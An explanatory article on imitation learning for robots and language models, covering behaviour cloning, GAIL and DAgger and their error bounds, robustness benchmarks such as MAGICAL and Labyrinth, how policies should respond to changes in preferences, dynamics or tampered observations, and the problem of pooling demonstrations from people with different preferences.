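# What Imitation Learning Policies Should Generalise Over: Preferences, Dynamics and Adversarial Inputs

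## How policies are learned from demonstrations, and what their guarantees assume

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from examples of someone acting well. A person guides a robot arm through a task a few hundred times, drives a car, or writes good answers to questions, and an algorithm fits a rule that reproduces what the person did. The method is useful because a person can show a robot how to load a dishwasher in an afternoon, but would find it hard to write a numerical score that rewards only good loading. Researchers have applied it to self-driving cars, helicopter flight, video games and text generation, and much of the recent work on general-purpose robot arms relies on it.

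The learned policy is then used in situations the demonstrator never faced. The dishwasher's owner may want the mugs stacked differently, the gripper may be worn, or somebody may have stuck a misleading label on the rack. Deciding what the policy should do in each case is harder than deciding how to copy the demonstrator, and the question is easier to state once we know the methods and the conditions under which they provably work.

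### The vocabulary

Suppose a robot arm has to move a mug from a kitchen counter to the top rack of a dishwasher. The *state* $s_t$ at step $t$ is everything that affects what happens next, including the angles of the arm's joints, the mug's position and whether its handle is wet. The robot has access only to an *observation* $o_t$, here two camera images and the readings of its joint sensors. It sends an *action* $a_t$, a small movement of the gripper, and the *dynamics* give the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, or a probability for each possible next state if the outcome is random. A *reward* scores each step or only the final result. Some authors use a cost instead, which is a reward with its sign reversed. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps in a run, so a ten-second task at ten actions a second has $T = 100$.

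A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that maps what the robot observes to an action, or to a probability for each action, and $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward it earns per run. The demonstrator, here a person with a remote control, also follows some policy $\pi_D$, though nobody can write it down. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) uses this standard framework, the Markov decision process, except that the learner never sees the reward, if one exists. The learner has only a record of the situations the demonstrator met and the actions they took.

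### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method treats that record as a prediction exercise. Given $n$ demonstrations, behaviour cloning picks the policy that minimises the log loss,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a^i_t \mid o^i_t)} .$$

The log loss for a step is 0.69 if the policy gave the demonstrator's actual action a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave that action a probability of one in a hundred. For motor commands, which are continuous numbers, the policy often outputs the centre of a bell curve of fixed width. Minimising the log loss is then equivalent to minimising the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated movements.

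Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this procedure is maximum-likelihood estimation over whole runs, meaning that it selects the policy under which the recorded runs were most probable. The dynamics contribute the same factor to that probability under every policy, so they don't affect which policy is selected. Behaviour cloning therefore needs no model of how the kitchen works. For the same reason, however, the loss contains no information about which of the demonstrator's habits were due to the dynamics.

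Supervised fine-tuning of language models, in which developers train a model on example answers, is also behaviour cloning. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics append that token to the text. Much of the theory below therefore applies to chatbots as well as robots, though it differs in one large way between discrete and continuous actions.

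### Inferring the reward, and adversarial imitation

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a detour. It first looks for a reward function that makes sense of the demonstrations, and then trains a policy to maximise that reward by trial and error. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, work with a version that looks for a cost function $c$ solving

$$\max_{c}\;\Big(\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c(s,a)] - H(\pi)\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[c(s,a)] .$$

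The first term is the lowest cost that any other policy can achieve, with a bonus $H(\pi)$ for keeping its actions varied, and the last is the demonstrator's cost. The maximisation favours cost functions that assign low cost to the demonstrator and high cost to other policies. Because the learned cost function ranks entire runs, training on it rewards a policy for returning to the task after a mistake, which fitting a policy one step at a time does not. Many such algorithms need a lot of computation because they solve a full reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the cost function.

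Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a cost function, with no restriction on its form, and then training a policy on it produces a policy that visits the same states and takes the same actions as the demonstrator, in the same proportions. They therefore proposed training the policy to match those proportions directly. Their algorithm, GAIL, trains two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. A reinforcement learning step then updates the policy to produce more pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the demonstrator's. The algorithm collects new runs from the updated policy and repeats both steps. The "adversarial" in GAIL's name refers to this contest between the networks during training, not to an attacker, and a policy trained with GAIL has no special protection against one.

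On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL mostly needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods tested. For a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator at every dataset size that Ho and Ermon tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning did better with less data. GAIL also has to act in the environment throughout training, about as much as an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs to learn the task from the true reward. In a simulator this takes computer time, but a robot training in a kitchen would break mugs.

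### Compounding error

The well-known explanation for the humanoid result is that a cloned policy's actions determine what it observes next. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far left, the camera shows a mug tilted in the fingers. The operator never let that happen during the demonstrations, so the policy has no example to follow. Its next action will probably be worse and lead to a view even less like those in the demonstrations.

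Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on a learned policy's extra cost relative to the demonstrator, which two of them had proved earlier. If the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $e$ per step, measured on the states that the demonstrator visits, then the chance of at least one mistake over $T$ steps is at most $eT$. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and after the first mistake the policy may do everything wrong, at a cost of up to $T$. The extra cost is therefore at most $eT^2$. With $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this bound is 100, the highest total cost possible, so it guarantees nothing.

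The pessimism is sometimes justified, though. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a sequence predictor receives the correct previous output in training but its own previous output in use. For an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if mistakes were independent.

Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), sends the policy out to make its mistakes while the demonstrator is still available:

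1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run that policy, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of at most $uTe$ plus a constant, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the demonstrator's own remaining cost. If the demonstrator can repair any mistake at once, $u$ is about 1 and the leading term in the example falls from 100 to 1. However, $e$ is now the error on the states that the learner visits, including untidy ones, and may be larger than the $e$ of plain cloning. Some mistakes also can't be repaired. For example, a dropped mug stays broken for the rest of the run, so $u$ is of the order of $T$ and the advantage over cloning disappears.

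### What the newer theory changes

For a long time the contrast between $T^2$ and $T$ was the textbook case for interactive correction. Foster and colleagues showed that it is partly an artefact of how people had analysed cloning. Suppose the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, and the learner chooses among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies of which the demonstrator's is one. Log-loss cloning on $n$ demonstrations then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

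$$J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} .$$

The horizon does not appear. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations hold the shortfall to a tenth of $R$, whether the task takes 50 steps or 500. (A neural network amounts to vastly more than a million candidates, so nobody should read the figure as a data budget.)

The proof is based on whole runs instead of steps. The learned policy and the demonstrator pass through identical states until the first departure, so the chance that a run contains a departure is the same whichever of the two is in control. The log loss keeps that chance small, and a run that contains a departure can lose at most $R$. When reward accrues at every step, $R$ equals $T$, and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, as DAgger's does in the favourable case.

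The guarantee depends heavily on its conditions. The candidate policies must share their parameters across time steps, as nearly all neural policies do. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the error shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. In that case, if there is also reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again rise with $T^2$, even for interactive methods. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found no significant increase in the shortfall as they raised the horizon from 50 to 500. The shortfall did grow when a small language model was trained to close brackets, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complicated policy. They also expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that existing theory does not capture well.

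A guarantee that bounds the chance of a departure somewhere in the run works for tokens, which can match the demonstrator's exactly, but is uninformative for continuous actions. A gripper movement practically never equals the demonstrator's to the last decimal, so the chance of a departure is 1 however good the policy is. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the demonstrators are smooth and predictable. They proved that any smooth, deterministic policy learned from the demonstrations alone can still suffer an error in use that grows like $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the demonstrator's data, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for $T = 100$ and about 17,000 for $T = 200$. The result holds whatever the learning algorithm, including inverse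 reinforcement learning unless it can interact with the environment.

If a demonstrator moves the arm in a perfectly straight line, the recordings contain no sideways slip, so they don't show what a sideways correction does. In their proof, Simchowitz and colleagues construct two possible worlds where the correction that damps a slip in one amplifies it in the other. Because both worlds produce identical recordings, the learner can't distinguish them, and a smooth policy that imitates well on the line must get one of them wrong. Someone who knew the dynamics could rule out the unstable policies.

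There are ways to avoid this problem, and robot engineers had already adopted some of them for other reasons. A policy can commit to a short sequence of actions without looking at the camera in between, which is known as action chunking. It can also draw its actions from a diffusion model, a generator whose randomness varies with the state. In simulations of the constructed system, both did better than plain cloning, which behaved worse in use as training went on even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Plain cloning is enough, however, when the demonstrations spread widely enough around the intended path. If the dynamics are themselves unstable, as when a robot balances a tray, the error of every method that learns only from recordings grows exponentially in the worst case. These results are theorems about the worst system in a family, and how often real robots resemble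 it is an empirical question. The walking figure evidently did not, though it also has continuous actions.

### What all the guarantees take for granted

All of these results compare two policies in the same environment. Simchowitz and colleagues define the learned policy as "deployed under the same dynamics" as the demonstrations. Foster and colleagues evaluate the learner and demonstrator in the same decision process, and DAgger collects its corrections in the system where the policy will later run. The demonstrator, dynamics and sensors are the same in training and use, and the proofs rely on all three staying the same.

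Real use departs from what the guarantees assume in three ways: people want other things, actions have other effects, and someone tampers with the policy's inputs. The classical bound holds for any cost function between 0 and 1, including that of a user who wants something else, but it guarantees such a user only a result not much worse than the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator put mugs in upside down and the user wants them upright, a perfect copy fails every time without violating the bound. The dynamics determine which states a run passes through, so if the gripper's friction changes, an error rate measured along the demonstrator's runs no longer bounds anything about the new ones. Most of the theory writes the policy as a function of the state, but a robot acts on images, and moving the camera changes the input even when the state is the same. The error rate $e$ is also an average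 over inputs that arise normally, so it gives no protection against an input that somebody has picked because the policy gets it wrong.

### Current robot policies and two common test suites

Most measurements of such failures concern vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build a VLA by taking a neural network already trained on images and text, largely from the web, and training it further on robot demonstrations, mainly by behaviour cloning. The VLA takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the top rack" and outputs actions. Some VLAs, such as Google DeepMind's RT-2, express a movement as a string of tokens. This makes the actions discrete again, but Simchowitz and colleagues note that the resulting rounding error can itself compound. Others, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, generate short chunks of continuous movement.

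Two suites of simulated tasks are commonly used to test these policies. In Robomimic, from 2021, a robot arm lifts a cube, drops a can into a bin or fits a square nut over a peg. Each task comes with two sets of human demonstrations, one from a single proficient operator and one from six operators of varying skill. LIBERO, from 2023, contains 130 household-style tasks with written instructions. It was designed for research on robots that learn one task after another, but developers of VLAs now use four groups of ten tasks from it, which vary the layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. Both suites report a success rate, the share of test runs in which the policy completes the task. In the standard form of either test, the robot, physics and cameras are the same as in the demonstrations, and only the starting positions of the objects differ from run to run.

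## Three kinds of change and the right response to each

A change to the goal, the dynamics or the inputs can make a policy fail, but each needs a different remedy, and fixing one failure can make another worse. For example, training a policy to ignore small differences between images helps it cope with a smudged camera, but also makes it worse at handling a mug that is full to the brim, because it ignores the small visual difference that shows the mug is full. It therefore helps to decide what the policy should do before measuring how well it does it.

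### What varies and what stays fixed

The correct action in state $s$, written $a^*(s; r, f)$, is the one that best serves the goal $r$ when the dynamics are $f$. The goal covers both what the person wants done and how. The policy has no direct access to $s$, $r$ or $f$. Its input is an observation $o = h(s)$, where $h$ represents the cameras and other sensors, and often an instruction in words. Changing the goal, the dynamics or the input, one at a time, gives three kinds of change.

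| Kind of change | What varies | What stays fixed | Correct action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference change | The goal, $r \to r'$ | State, dynamics, sensors | Usually changes | A new owner wants the mugs upside down |
| Dynamics change | What actions do, $f \to f'$ | State, goal, sensors | Usually changes | Worn gripper pads let the mug slip |
| Tampered observation | What the policy receives, $o \to o'$ | State, goal, dynamics | Stays the same | Someone alters the video feed so that the rack appears further left |

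A change in dynamics or preferences does not always require a different action. A firm grip may hold the mug with both new and worn pads, and an owner who doesn't care how the mugs stand will accept the demonstrator's arrangement. A new arrangement of mugs on the counter fits none of the rows, because the state is new but the goal and dynamics are the same. The correct action is whatever $a^*$ gives for that state.

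The definition of tampering follows *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), in which an adversary replaces the observation that the policy acts on, while the environment still transitions from the true state. Attackers can also alter a physical object in front of the camera. Strictly, that changes the state, but the same reasoning applies as long as the correct action stays the same. Accidents, such as a knocked camera, can also corrupt observations. The correct action is the same whether the cause is an accident or an attack, but an attacker can search for the image that the policy handles worst.

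*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes differently, by their effect on what the policy receives and what it must do. A change is visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would act differently, and one change can be several of these at once. Telling the robot to put the carrot in the sink instead of on the plate is a semantic and behavioural change. A heavier carrot or a more slippery table is only a behavioural change, because it doesn't show in the first image or the instruction. Of the fifteen earlier benchmarks, datasets and policies the paper tabulates, only two cover hidden changes to an object, such as its mass or friction. The paper's new benchmark on a public robot dataset doesn't cover them either.

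### Responsiveness, invariance and abstention

For any two situations a policy may meet, the right response depends on whether the correct action differs between them and whether the policy can distinguish them from its input. The input is everything the policy receives, including the instruction and any recent images it keeps in memory.

- If the correct actions differ and the inputs differ, the policy needs responsiveness.
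- If the correct action is the same and the inputs differ, it needs invariance.
- If the correct actions differ and the inputs are the same, no rule that maps inputs to actions can be right in both situations. The policy needs more information, and until it has some, it should consider abstention.

A policy should respond to a change in preferences only if its input includes information about it, because a kitchen looks the same whoever owns it. When a change in dynamics is hidden, the policy should first abstain or act cautiously, and may later need to respond to the change, since a heavy mug looks like a light one until the gripper starts to lift it and the mug lags behind. The policy should be invariant to tampering where possible, but it can't be if the altered image is identical to an unaltered image of another situation that requires a different action.

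Recent work on robot policies sets the same two requirements. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) defines a visually robust policy as one whose actions stay roughly the same when distracting objects, viewpoint or table texture change, and change meaningfully when the target object does, for instance when it lies at another angle. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (2026) extends the idea to edited instructions, such as those with a different destination or order of steps, and requires the policy to abandon its original behaviour in response. This requirement is weak because a policy can abandon the old action and still choose a wrong new one.

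Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) give a stricter version in *One Word, Different Action*, holding the physical state $s$ fixed and changing only the instruction $x$. A rewording $x^+$ that keeps the task satisfies $a^*(x,s) = a^*(x^+,s)$, and an edit $x^-$ that alters the task satisfies $a^*(x,s) \neq a^*(x^-,s)$. A model passes the invariance test if it gives the same correct answer to $x$ and $x^+$, and the sensitivity test if its answers to $x$ and $x^-$ differ and are both correct. The authors built the tests from 85 scenes recorded with a real robot and tried four language models, which chose objects or sequences of actions from a list. All four kept a correct answer after a rewording more reliably than they updated it after a change of task. Three of them sometimes failed an instruction that combined several constraints after handling each constraint correctly by itself. The study tested only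 the choice of action, so it does not show whether a policy that moves an arm has the same bias.

### A rug, a full mug and a road sign

Suppose a person demonstrates how to carry laundry through a hall and walks around the rug every time. They may want to keep the rug clean, which is a preference, or they may know that it slips, which is a fact about the dynamics. The recordings are the same either way, and since nobody steps on the rug in them, they don't show what would happen if someone did.

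If the owner puts a non-slip mat under the rug, the robot should still go round if the reason was cleanliness, but may cross if the reason was slipping. If the owner instead says that dirt no longer matters, the reverse holds. The definitions classify both changes correctly, since the mat alters the dynamics and the remark alters the goal, but the right response also depends on the reason for the original behaviour. Here the robot can go round without knowing the reason, because the detour takes a few seconds and is acceptable under both explanations, but it would have to ask if the rug filled the hall.

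The full mug looks almost the same as an empty one, with only a dark line near the rim, but it is heavier and will spill if the arm tilts it. This counts as a dynamics change only if the developers left the mug's contents out of the state, because the same lift then has a different effect in the same state. If the state includes how full the mug is, one set of dynamics covers all mugs. Either way, the robot should lift slowly and keep the mug level, and it should be able to tell this from the visible coffee. If an opaque lid hid the coffee, the robot would have to detect that the mug was full from the first centimetre of the lift.

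The case also shows why nobody can write a fixed list of the visual details a policy should ignore. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) points out that which details matter depends on the task and the state. A shadow or a patch of surface texture may be irrelevant at one moment and indicate how an object is lying at another, so training for invariance can remove a cue the policy needs. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this for image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small alterations that changed what an image showed, as judged by human labellers, but left the classifier's answer the same. Some of the classifiers had been proven not to change their answer under any alteration of that size, so they were certain to make this mistake. Defences against the more familiar attack, which changes the answer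 without changing what the image shows, made classifiers worse at handling this one. A robot policy that must not react to small changes in pixels faces the same conflict when such a change means that a mug is full.

In the road sign example, suppose the limit is 50. In one town, years of weather have made the 5 look like an 8, and in another, somebody has painted it to look that way. The correct speed is still 50 in both towns, so the definitions treat the two signs alike. The signs differ in how often and how badly things go wrong. Weather damage doesn't depend on what a car's software misreads, so an error rate measured in ordinary driving covers the worn sign but not the painted one.

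Many cases fall in between. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021) observes that stickers are common on traffic signs in big cities, and the sign-recognition models it examined handled them very badly, regardless of why people put them there. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adds that stop signs blow over or were never put up, and that pedestrians wear shirts with signs printed on them. A car has to cope with all of this, so a classifier that resists imperceptible alterations but reads ordinary signs less well may be a poor choice.

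A skilful enough painter can make the image the same as that of a genuine 80 sign. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses almost this example of an alteration that the system may be unable to detect. Training for invariance cannot help then, because a policy that drove at 50 past the forged sign would also drive at 50 past every real 80 sign. The car needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a map, or has to slow down until it has some. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) supports this with the result that, against an optimal adversary, an optimal policy that applies one fixed rule at every step may not exist. If the road authority raises the limit and puts up a new 80 sign, the correct speed does change. That sign differs from the forgery only in who had the right to put it up, which the image does not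 show.

### MAGICAL: changing one thing at a time

For years researchers mostly tested imitation learning in the environment that had supplied the demonstrations, which gives no information about how a policy handles these kinds of change. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early systematic alternative. MAGICAL is a flat simulated world in which a small robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around. Its eight tasks include pushing a block into the far corner, lining the blocks up, and sorting them by colour. Each run gets a score from 0, for doing nothing, to 1, for perfect performance.

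In each task, all the demonstrations start from one fixed arrangement, the demonstration variant. The trained policy is then tested on other variants. Most change one aspect each: positions by up to 5% of their range (Jitter); all positions and orientations (Layout); colours; shapes; or friction and motor strength (Dynamics). Two harder variants change the number of blocks along with their appearance and position, or everything at once. Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations per task and trained each policy on ten of them. They used five random seeds for each method and task, and 100 test runs per variant. Here are the average scores of behaviour cloning and of GAIL, the adversarial method that interacts with the environment during training. The Dynamics row averages the per-task scores in Toyer and colleagues' appendix.

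| Variant | Behaviour cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Jitter | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Colour | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Shape | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Dynamics | 0.61 | 0.70 |

New positions lowered scores the most, though new colours lowered GAIL's almost as much. In one task, where the robot has to push out the block whose colour doesn't match its surroundings, the policy drove the robot in the same forward arc wherever it started. When the number of blocks changed too, neither method scored above 0.2 on any task.

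The colour and shape variants test invariance in some tasks and responsiveness in others, and the averages hide the difference. When the robot has to push blocks of one colour into a region of that colour, their shape is irrelevant, and new shapes barely hurt GAIL (0.94 to 0.93). When it has to sort blocks by shape, new shapes require new movements, and GAIL fell from 0.44 to 0.01 and cloning from 0.35 to 0.01. A policy that largely repeats its old movements would produce this pattern. The policies did not reliably ignore irrelevant changes either. When the task is to drive into a coloured region, the colour doesn't affect the right action, yet recolouring the region lowered cloning from 0.89 to 0.60 and GAIL from 1.00 to 0.40.

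The Dynamics scores look good, but they are weak evidence that a policy could handle a large change, such as a broken motor or a load ten times heavier. Toyer and colleagues describe the change they tested as subtle, and a robot that receives a new image eight times a second can correct small movement errors as it goes.

Some standard remedies helped a little. Shifting, rotating and recolouring the training images raised cloning's Jitter score from 0.37 to 0.56, but its Layout score only from 0.12 to 0.14. On new layouts, a camera that followed the robot worked better than a fixed view of the whole area, with which GAIL scored 0.03. Training one network on all eight tasks mostly didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

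MAGICAL does not test generalisation over preferences or adversarial inputs. Each task has the same scoring rule in every variant, so the preferences never change, and the variants are drawn at random, not chosen to defeat the policy.

One referee in the published NeurIPS reviews of *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020) objected that it did not test imitation learning at all. The referee argued that ordinary imitation learning assumes the same dynamics in training and use, so cloning and GAIL would naturally fail when the dynamics changed. Toyer and colleagues accepted the point about terminology and adopted the name "robust imitation learning" for what they measure. But changed dynamics do not explain the failures, because the methods did worst on new layouts, which leave the physics unchanged, and scored almost as well as before when the physics changed.

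The same referee complained that the scores were noisy. Toyer and colleagues replied that most of the spread comes from pooling easy and hard tasks, and that repeated runs on one task mostly agree much better. Another referee thought the tasks were artificial and disliked the requirement that existing methods be able to solve them. Toyer and colleagues replied that the requirement applies only to the demonstration variants, and that existing methods often fail on the test variants. The worry about artificiality still stands, because MAGICAL's policies were small networks trained on ten demonstrations of pushing blocks, and their scores don't predict those of a VLA built on a pretrained vision model.

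### Labyrinth: new walls, new goals

Five years later, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, found that plain copying could still score well on popular tests, so a good score on such a test is no evidence that a policy has learned the task. In MountainCar, a cart must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. They recorded one expert run, which scored −106.5, and replayed its actions blindly in 100 new runs. The replays averaged −104.9, and both scores are above the −110 needed to solve the task. For a simulated hopping robot, finding the most similar recorded state and copying the expert's action scored 3,530, compared with the expert's 3,536.

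Their replacement, Labyrinth, is a set of small grid mazes. The policy receives a picture of the whole maze and moves up, down, left or right, and the correct moves are known for every square. Changing the walls changes what a move does, since a step into a wall leaves the policy where it was, while moving the goal square changes where the policy should end up. Labyrinth therefore comes closer than MAGICAL to testing a dynamics change and a goal change separately, although both are visible in the picture, unlike hidden friction or an unstated preference.

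Gavenski and Rodrigues trained six methods on 100 five-by-five mazes, with the start always at the bottom left and the goal at the top right. The methods' success rates ranged from 4% to 75% on the training mazes, but from 0% to 5% on 100 new mazes with the same start and goal, where cloning scored 2% and DAgger 4%. When only the start moved and the walls and goal were kept from training, success stayed close to the training level. Cloning, for instance, scored 40%, compared with 37% in training. When both the start and goal moved within walls from training, every method scored 0%.

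Weak training partly explains these numbers. Cloning for ten times as long solved all the training mazes and 34% of the new ones, and a larger image network raised the second figure to 53%. Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that the networks learn to recognise local patterns of walls rather than to navigate. That is plausible, but a hundred mazes is not many, and an improvement from 2% to 53% without new data suggests that the limit is still unknown. The zeros come from the small network and the shorter training. Nearly all the demonstrated moves also went up or right, so a new start and goal required moves that the policies had rarely seen. The test therefore can't distinguish a failure to understand goals from a habit of going up and right.

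### Should a policy generalise intent or behaviour?

Toyer and colleagues assume that a policy should generalise the intent behind the demonstrations. For example, the owner of a household robot wants it to learn, without needing thirty demonstrations, that she washes her purple cravat separately on purpose.

1. People give demonstrations because of what the demonstrated behaviour achieves.
2. In use, some circumstances will differ from those of the demonstrations.
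3. In some of those circumstances, the demonstrated behaviour no longer achieves what the person wanted, and some other behaviour would.
4. A policy that has captured what the person wanted can find that other behaviour, and a policy that has captured only the behaviour cannot.
5. So a policy for use beyond the conditions of its demonstrations should generalise the intent.

*Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2019) states the first premise for robots, that in many cases the exact actions matter less than the demonstrator's goal. Exceptions include dance, where the movements are the goal. The premise still holds if the manner of doing something counts as part of what the person wants, but this makes the intent harder to infer. The second and third premises are hard to dispute after MAGICAL, where repeating the old arc in a new layout pushed the wrong block or none.

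*NeuroCERIL* (2022) illustrates the fourth with a demonstrator who swaps two objects by holding one in the air while moving the other into its place. A robot that has understood "swap" can do it another way, such as by setting the first object on the table if it has only one arm. Infants do something similar. Toyer and colleagues cite a finding that 14-month-olds still imitate what they saw an adult do with an object when its colour, its shape or the room changes.

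The main objection is that the fourth premise assumes the policy can find out what the person wanted, but demonstrations fit many intents. In *NeuroCERIL*'s scheme, if intention X produces actions A and B, intention Y produces C, and intention Z produces all three, then a recording of A, B, C fits "X and then Y" and Z equally well. In *Motion Reasoning*, a demonstrator achieves two things with one movement of a box of crackers, so putting the box into storage may or may not have been the aim. The recording does not show intent directly, and people often change their intent halfway through a task, as *IDIL* (2024) notes. Theorists have also proved that behaviour alone cannot determine what someone prefers, even with unlimited data.

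One response is to compare several demonstrations. *Combined Task and Action Learning from Human Demonstrations for Mobile Manipulation Applications* (2019) has a robot learn how to arrange objects on a table by giving most weight to the spatial relations that vary least across demonstrations. If the cup always ends up right beside the plate and the fork lands anywhere, the cup's position probably matters. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) studied a similar approach in people, asking them to explain 35 deliberately ambiguous behaviours, each after one video clip and again after three, to find out how they resolve ambiguity when they get more information. Comparing demonstrations works only if they vary in the right respect. A hundred consistent trips round the rug still fit both explanations, but a single demonstration with the non-slip mat in place would have distinguished them.

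Another reply relies on the demonstrator's cooperation. *Motion Reasoning* assumes that people try to make their goal clear, and Toyer and colleagues chose MAGICAL's demonstrations to rule out obvious misreadings. Where they couldn't, they dropped the test. For example, the task of pushing a block into the far corner has no Layout variant, because the demonstrations fit "push it to the top left" and "push it to the opposite side" equally well, and these instructions lead to different results once the block starts elsewhere. MAGICAL's scores therefore measure how well a policy generalises an intent that a human observer could recognise, whereas demonstrations from ordinary users aren't screened for clarity.

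However, the objection does not favour copying behaviour, because every policy settles the ambiguity somehow once circumstances change. A cloned policy that keeps walking round the rug after the mat goes down behaves as if cleanliness had been the reason, although nobody decided that it was. The objection does show that the conclusion is incomplete. If all the intents that fit the demonstrations lead to the same action, the policy can take it without knowing which intent is right. If they lead to different actions, "generalise the intent" does not determine which one to take, and someone has to supply the missing fact. Toyer and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary imitation learning provides no way to ask the demonstrator what an ambiguous demonstration meant.

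## Training on demonstrators who want different things

Even one person's demonstrations can fit several intents, and when demonstrations come from a group, the people may actually have different intents. One operator may stand every mug upside down while another leaves them upright, and the training algorithm receives both sets of recordings together, often without a record of who made which. Developers pool demonstrations from several operators because a general-purpose robot needs more than one person can record. What the policy learns depends on the loss, the form of its output, and how often two people acted differently when the image was nearly the same.

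### The average of two good answers

Suppose several people steer a delivery robot past a box in the middle of a corridor. Of these demonstrators, 60% pass on the left, which we write as the action −1, and 40% pass on the right, +1. The box fills the space from −0.5 to +0.5. The camera image is the same in every recording, so a policy trained on squared error has to pick one number $a$ that minimises

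$$L(a) = 0.6\,(a+1)^2 + 0.4\,(a-1)^2 .$$

The derivative of the loss is $2a + 0.4$, which is zero at $a = -0.2$, so the robot drives into the box, although no demonstrator ever did. The optimisation has worked correctly, because the loss is 0.96 at −0.2, compared with 1.6 for always passing on the left and 2.4 for always passing on the right. More demonstrations in the same proportions only bring the policy closer to −0.2.

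Absolute error is lowest at the median action instead of the mean. Here the median is −1, so the robot avoids the box, but the 40% of demonstrators who went right no longer influence its action. If the demonstrators split evenly, every action from −1 to +1 has the same absolute error, so the loss no longer rules out a collision.

A policy that chooses between the tokens "left" and "right" can give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of averaging the two actions, but it still has to stick to its choice. If the robot needs three steps before its position shows which way it is going, and the policy draws each step independently, all three steps go the same way only 28% of the time ($0.6^3 + 0.4^3$). Giving the policy a memory of its recent actions solves this, and so does having it commit to a chunk of several actions at once.

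If users have the same preferences as the demonstrators, a policy that reproduces the 60/40 split exactly passes on the user's preferred side in only 52% of runs ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), compared with 60% for a policy that always goes left. Deciding whose preference to serve is a separate problem, but a policy that has already merged the preferences in training leaves no way to solve it.

### Noise, skill, habit and preference

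Whether to average demonstrations, select among them or separate them depends on why they differ. If one person aims for the same path every time but their hand shakes, averaging is appropriate because the mean of the recordings is usually closer to the intended path than a single recording is.

| Why demonstrations differ | How it shows in the recordings | What training should do |
|---|---|---|
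| Noise | Scatter around one path, different each time the same person repeats the task | Average it out |
| Skill | Some people are slower, jerkier or miss more grasps, and all would agree which runs are better | Favour the better runs |
| Habit | Distinct paths that work equally well, and nobody minds which one the robot takes | Settle on any one of them |
| Preference | Distinct paths or results, each of which its demonstrator would defend | Keep them apart, and record who wanted which |

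A robot's recorded joint angles don't show whether its operator moved out of habit or preference, though asking the operator would. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) describes some people who pick up a nut by reaching across a table and then down, and others who reach down and then across, without either group having thought about it. The paper contrasts this with whether to pour the milk before the cereal, which people do have views about.

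Skill is easier to detect, but still hard to detect reliably. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* that less proficient operators took longer to finish, which makes the length of a run a natural measure of skill. But in one of Gandhi and colleagues' tasks, newcomers finished sooner than the proficient operator (264 steps on average, compared with 307) because they tipped a fried egg out of a pan in a different way. Keeping only the fastest runs would have discarded the proficient operator's. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning to Discern* that estimating skill without external quality labels is ill-posed, since equally skilled people differ from each other and the same person varies between attempts.

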